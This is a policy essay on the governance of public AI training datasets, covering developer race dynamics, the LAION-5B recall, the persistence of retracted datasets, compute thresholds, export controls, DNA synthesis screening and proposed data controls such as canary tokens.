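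The figure of two to three days is a forecast that depends heavily on what Anthropic stopped, so it doesn't prove that restraint is pointless when there are several developers. A company with no rivals that postponed one run and kept researching might gain almost as little time. To isolate the effect of the number of developers, researchers would have to model the same delay with one developer, five and fifty. The figure also leaves out the purpose of the delay. Using the time to improve security could prevent a theft of the weights, which would keep another group from getting the model at all.

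In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

Reducing the number of companies would not remove the need for a regulator. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nobody can rely on the industry to restrain itself, and points out that Amodei's concerns did not lead him to delay taking Anthropic public. He adds that bank inspectors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An American regulator would not be enough for the slowdown Lifland wants. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably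 necessary.

### What a small industry puts at risk

The companies that would have to slow down also warn against concentrating development. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, while also proposing shared limits on how capable AI should become. They run one of the few companies that would hold this power, so they have an interest in how people see it, but the argument doesn't depend on their word. A company with the only highly capable model could refuse to serve its critics, favour its own products or use the model to influence politics. A government that controlled the company could do the same with the force of law, and inspectors who worked for that government would offer little protection.

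According to Parekh, in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Officials could do this because they knew exactly which companies to approach. That is a great advantage if a model is dangerous, but the same power would let a government cut off millions of people for a bad reason. If only two or three companies built good models, those people would have few alternatives. Open-weight models already on customers' own servers would keep working.

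Dependence on a few models also lets one flaw do more damage. Suppose ten hospitals use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes it unusable. All ten would then lose it together. If each hospital uses a different model with the same 1% risk, and the faults are independent, there is a 9.6% chance each year that at least one hospital is affected, but almost no chance that all ten are. More developers therefore mean more frequent small failures and fewer large ones. This is usually better when the other hospitals can take the patients, but worse when a single failure is catastrophic, as with a model that helps somebody start a pandemic.

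A public dataset may provide less of this variety than one would expect from the number of new developers. If fifty newcomers all train on the same corpus, their models will probably share its gaps, and anyone who slips malicious text into it can reach all fifty. However, outsiders can search a public corpus for such text.

Outside scrutiny, such as research on what models memorise, is the benefit most clearly linked to open data. O'Brien and colleagues also started their filtering experiment from a public web corpus, and they released their models, so others can check the result.

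Little of this research requires more companies at the frontier. A university team needs a public corpus, enough compute for modest-sized models and permission to publish its findings. A trusted research environment can give safety researchers the access they need to hazardous biological data without a public release. Safety research is therefore a strong reason to publish ordinary text but a weaker reason to publish dangerous records.

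### Resilience or nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organizations. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that such nonproliferation is very hard to enforce, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, and that it concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They favor resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever has the models. For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

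Their argument is convincing for general web text. Withholding another filtered crawl would do little to stop a fraudster who can already download a better model than one trained on that crawl. Better filters would protect people from fraud committed with any of these models.

The reply is that some harms leave no time to adapt. A company can often fix software within days, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency approval. A new pandemic could kill a great many people in that time. Even software fixes can arrive too late. The Firefox exploits that Epoch AI reported in October worked before users had received the updates. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that society should prepare for pandemics anyway, with measures such as DNA screening and cleaner indoor air. It should, but those defences take years to build, and the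 argument for restricting data is strongest before they exist.

The two approaches can also support each other. Ball values oversight of the frontier partly because it shows governments abilities that many more people will soon have. A few months' warning is useful only if somebody uses the time to build defences. Some of the objections to nonproliferation are also weaker when the restriction covers records instead of developers. Keeping 15,000 measurements of dangerous viruses in a secured system doesn't require anyone to get a licence to train a language model, and it doesn't limit the number of AI companies.

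### Three different counts

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different groups. Ball writes that a small number of firms build frontier systems. Amodei, in the essay that Mowshowitz quotes, writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Both can be right, because fewer developers are at the frontier than above a given capability threshold. The people who use the models are a third and much larger group.

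| Group | Main worry | Effect of releasing general web text | Effect of releasing hazardous scientific data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers at the frontier | A race that nobody can slow | Very small, because compute limits entry | Very small |
| Developers above a capability threshold | One careless or malicious developer | Usually small, because better open-weight models already exist | Possibly large, because some scientific models are cheap to train |
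| Users of their models | Misuse that safeguards don't stop | None directly | None directly, unless someone shares a model trained on the data |

A public dataset mainly changes the second group. The unilateralist's curse applies to that group, where N is the number of developers whose models could cause the harm in question. For web text, the steward should count only developers who can cross the threshold with the dataset but could not have crossed it with a model they can download. The race model mostly concerns the first group, so it is a weak argument against releasing a web corpus that does not change the leaders' positions.

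The number of users depends more on how developers release their models than on how many developers there are. If fifty new companies each run a monitored service, a regulator has fifty companies to inspect. But a single company that publishes its weights can give the same ability to anyone with suitable hardware, and Ball notes that developers of open models often can't monitor how people use them. To estimate how far an ability will spread, a steward should therefore ask whether the developers likely to use the dataset intend to publish their weights.

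## Governing models after the data are public

A steward that finds a problem in a public dataset can correct or withdraw its own copy, but it can't recall other people's copies or change models already trained on the data. Most of the remaining controls apply to large training runs, to finished models before release, or to the physical materials an attacker would need. Many of these controls don't cover small scientific models. A steward therefore has to prepare for a recall before releasing the dataset, while it still has some control.

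### The recall of LAION-5B

The best-documented recall is of LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5.8 billion links to web images with captions, which the German non-profit LAION published in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) compared the images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, using digital fingerprints so that nobody had to view them. He found more than 3,000 suspected instances, and outside organisations confirmed about a third, according to 404 Media.

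LAION took the dataset down at once and urged users to delete or clean their copies. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset held illegal images unless they had taken extraordinary precautions.

LAION took eight months to repair the dataset. British and Canadian child-protection groups supplied 16.2 million fingerprints of known abuse images (LAION, 2024). LAION had computed fingerprints for its own images in March 2023 to stop anyone from slipping false images into the dataset, so it could look for matches without opening suspect links. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel's report had confirmed. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the figure covers only images the groups had already catalogued.

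On 30 August 2024 LAION released the cleaned dataset as Re-LAION-5B. People with old copies could compare the two and delete the entries missing from the new one. Publishing a list of only the 2,236 suspect links would have helped people find illegal images, so LAION hid them among other deletions. The less strict of its two new versions leaves out about 65 million entries, or about 29,000 for every suspect link. Few stewards of biological data could do the same, because hiding 1,000 hazardous measurements at that ratio would mean deleting about 29 million harmless ones.

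LAION can't tell how many people cleaned their copies. Some researchers moved to the new version. For example, *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) built a dataset from it.

The models were harder to withdraw than the dataset. Runway, an AI company, had trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on LAION images. In August 2024, eight months after LAION withdrew the dataset, Hugging Face was recording more than 6 million downloads of the model a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Runway removed the model late that month and called this a planned deprecation. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn as well. Civitai, another host,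 still offered Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it. People unconnected with Runway also uploaded a copy to Hugging Face, which is described in the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that distribution of the images LAION-5B linked to was hard to stop because no central host held them. But because the dataset contained only links, once an image was taken off its original website, anyone who had not yet downloaded it could no longer get it through the dataset. This made LAION-5B easier to govern in one respect than a dataset of text or DNA sequences, which contains the material itself. Copies of such a dataset stay complete even if the original source is taken down.

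### Retracted datasets that stayed in use

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan tracked the use of two datasets for recognising faces and people, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's DukeMTMC. The creators withdrew both in April 2019 after criticism over privacy. Peng and colleagues read about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or something derived from it. In the sampled papers from 2020 alone, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, counting derivatives. Scaled up to all the citing papers, that is roughly 270 and 370 uses in the year after withdrawal.

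Most of this use was through derivatives, such as cropped or cleaned versions. Licences did little to prevent it. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but just 3 of the 21 code repositories offering models trained on it repeated that condition. The creators also didn't clearly explain to users why the dataset had been removed. Microsoft told a journalist that it was because "the research challenge is over", and the dataset's website showed only filler text.

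Corrections to individual records also fail to reach training data. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers, for 38,422 retracted papers. He found about 12,200 of them, and for 79% of a sample of 145, the collection didn't mention the retraction anywhere. Gracia's company sells related tools, and an AI model did most of the checking, but he published his data and reported his failed tests.

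Gracia also showed language models two versions of passages from EU law, one with an error and one with the EU's later correction. Without labels, the models picked the corrected version 53% of the time. When he labelled each version with its date and marked the correction, the four larger models picked the corrected version 99 to 100% of the time. The labels were in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that labels in training data would work as well. It is still a good reason for stewards to give every record a field for corrections and retractions, which developers can use to filter the data.

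### What to prepare before release

Each release needs a version number. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that researchers used the small Iris dataset for years before anyone noticed that several versions with different measurements were in circulation. The steward should also publish a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, so that users can tell whether their copy is current and intact. With checksums for individual records, a steward can check the records against a new list of hazards, as LAION did. However, checksums find only exact copies. Changing one letter of a DNA sequence changes its checksum, so biological data also need a search for similar sequences.

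Developers who keep a contact list can tell a dataset's users about a problem. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of real and faked videos, plans to admit only verified academic researchers and record who receives the data. If a participant withdraws, it will notify every recipient, who must then delete that person's recordings. A fully public dataset can offer a voluntary mailing list instead. LAION asks people who download Re-LAION-5B to give their affiliation and agree to research use, but the dataset's open licence lets them pass copies on.

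People also need a way to ask for a removal. *HABIT* (2026), a set of videos for training robots, gives participants an email address and promises to remove their recordings from its own sites within 14 business days, but warns them that downloaded copies can't be recalled. By contrast, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes someone who found their medical records through LAION-5B. One of the dataset's creators told them that the website hosting the images was responsible. Fourteen business days is reasonable for a privacy request but too slow for a dangerous sequence, so a steward should be able to suspend downloads the same day.

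Researchers who find a hazard need a private way to report it. LAION says it learned of Thiel's findings from the press, one day before he published them. A steward who then withdraws the data should leave a notice at the original address, explaining why and pointing to any replacement. The notice should not identify any hazardous record.

Advance warning of a withdrawal can encourage copying. In 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove models that imitate real people, and gave uploaders a short time before doing so. 404 Media reported that users organised to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face. A steward should therefore stop downloads before explaining the withdrawal.

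Releasing a dataset in stages limits how many copies exist when somebody finds a problem. A steward might start with a few testers under contract, then open the data to registered users, and finally to everyone. But the delay helps only if the testers run the right checks. Thiel published his findings about 21 months after LAION-5B's release, so a pause of a few weeks would probably have achieved nothing by itself. Matching the images against the child-protection groups' lists during those weeks might have caught many of the abuse images.

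### Compute thresholds and reporting

Large training runs need many chips for weeks, which leaves records with cloud companies and data-centre operators. Governments use the amount of compute to decide which developers to supervise. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. As Singhal (2026) notes in *The Conscience Fallacy*, developers of such models must evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

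Every model in this table falls below the EU threshold. The compute figures are the estimates used earlier.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 10²⁰ | 0.001% |
| Largest protein model in Maiwald and colleagues' filtering experiments | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 0.06% |
| Comma, trained on the Common Pile | 8.4 × 10²² | 0.8% |
| Soofi S | 5 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% |

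Both protein models would also have fallen below the lower US threshold for biological models. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, but only if it knows about the model. One of the criteria is the quality or size of the training data.

Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, argue that thresholds miss small models trained on very specific data. In one of their examples, a specialised model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a test of outlining objects in photographs, while a general model with 3 billion scored 73.4. This shows that a specialised model can beat a much larger one at its own task, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset, because the models also differ in design. Better public data also weaken a fixed threshold over time. With a compute multiplier of 2, an ability that used to take 10²⁵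 FLOP takes only 5 × 10²⁴.

Compute records can't show which data a model was trained on. A cloud company's records of chips, hours and electricity would look almost identical for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models.

A regulator needs the developer's cooperation to check a model's training data. Hausenloy and colleagues describe an emerging method called proof-of-training-data. In one version, the developer saves copies of the model throughout training, and an auditor reruns short stretches of the training to check that the declared data turn one copy into the next. This could expose a false report from a known company, but it can't find a developer who never reports a model.

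### Tests before release and summaries of training data

Testers can measure whether a finished model helps with a dangerous task without knowing what data it was trained on. For an open-weight model, they should also test it after fine-tuning it on hazardous records, since anyone who downloads the model can do the same, often cheaply. These tests have to happen before the weights are published, while the developer can still withhold them.

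In the United States, it is unclear who must submit to such checks. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto federal licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published the system's framework by mid-October, so it was unclear which models it covered. Courts may also limit a licensing law. According to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026), it is unsettled whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

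The EU also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, even if they release the weights openly. Under the Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and the main websites they crawled. A steward can search these summaries for developers to notify about a problem. However, the summaries don't list individual records, and developers can describe smaller public datasets in general terms, so a few thousand hazardous measurements could easily go unnamed.

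Many scientific models don't need a summary because they don't count as general-purpose. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Comma's training compute was just below that threshold, and a protein model that only predicts sequences meets neither condition.

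### Export controls and published material

US export rules generally exempt published technology and software. A January 2025 rule on AI required licences to export the weights of some closed models but also exempted published weights. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

This exemption gives laboratories an incentive to publish, because one that needs a licence to send controlled technical data to a single foreign partner may need none to publish the same data for everyone. A steward shouldn't treat the lack of a licence requirement as evidence that a release is safe.

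China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Weights that Chinese companies have already published would probably stay free to share. The rules could have more effect on future models if officials can intervene before the first release. Such intervention would affect developers everywhere, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

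Controls are much more powerful while a company runs the model itself. The Commerce Department, for example, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its best models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so in June 2026 it switched the models off for all customers, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Khawam concludes that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints.

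Large models could plausibly be controlled before publication or through the supply of advanced chips needed to train and run them. Neither approach helps much against a small protein model that runs on one ordinary server. Just Security adds that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse.

### Screening DNA orders

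An AI model can suggest a dangerous DNA sequence, but somebody still has to make it. Many laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, some of which screen orders by comparing each sequence with known threats and checking the customer. Screening still works after a dataset has spread, because the company doesn't need to know which model produced the sequence or what data trained it.

Screening DNA synthesis orders also has gaps. Some companies don't screen, and a laboratory with its own synthesis machine may not need to place an order. NTI has pointed out that the new US rules bind only researchers with federal funding. Software that looks for similarity to known threats may also miss a sequence that a model has substantially redesigned. Stewards of new hazardous data could help screening companies recognise such sequences by giving them confidential access to the data. Screening does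 not address cyberattacks or other harms that don't require DNA.

### The data controls that Hausenloy and colleagues propose

Hausenloy and colleagues propose five main mechanisms that cover data from production to training. Some depend on controlling who gets the data, so they lose most of their effect when anyone can download it.

| Mechanism | Who acts | What remains if the dataset is free to download |
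|---|---|---|
| Canary tokens | Producers mark hazardous documents | Helps developers who want to exclude them |
| Mandatory filtering | Developers remove hazardous material | Works for developers that a regulator can inspect |
| Dataset reporting | Large developers and data vendors report to an auditor | Still works for large developers |
| Dataset security | Developers and data collectors prevent theft and tampering | Protects restricted records and the steward's master copy |
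| Customer checks | Vendors verify buyers' identities | Almost nothing, because no sale takes place |

A canary token is a unique string of characters hidden in a document. A producer would register the token with a regulator, which would privately tell developers to search for it and exclude any document containing it. If a finished model can reproduce the token, that is also strong evidence that it trained on the document. But the producer must add the token before release, and a malicious developer can delete it. A leaked list of tokens would help someone find the hazardous documents, so the regulator would have to guard the list as carefully as the data.

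Mandatory filtering has the same weakness, because a malicious developer would keep the documents. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that governments could work with developers on filtering instead of requiring it.

Public release weakens reporting requirements less than other controls, because they apply to whoever trains the model, wherever the data came from. An auditor could use these reports to check whether a large developer had trained on a dataset that its steward later withdrew. Hausenloy and colleagues propose starting with developers whose training costs exceed a set amount, to spare small companies. That threshold would exempt most of the small biological models that cause the most concern. A regulator could close part of this gap by requiring a report from anyone who trains on listed hazardous data, whatever the training cost, though the rule would still depend on people reporting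 their own training.

A steward can restore a weaker form of customer checks by requiring accounts for bulk downloads of new versions. The checks remain fully useful for data that only one organisation holds.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest introducing the mechanisms in three phases, starting with canary tokens, then adding reporting and customer checks, and finally filtering and security if they prove necessary. That order makes sense for a government that wants to start with the cheapest measures and learn from them. But a steward about to publish a dataset has to filter the data and secure the hazardous records first, before anyone can download them.
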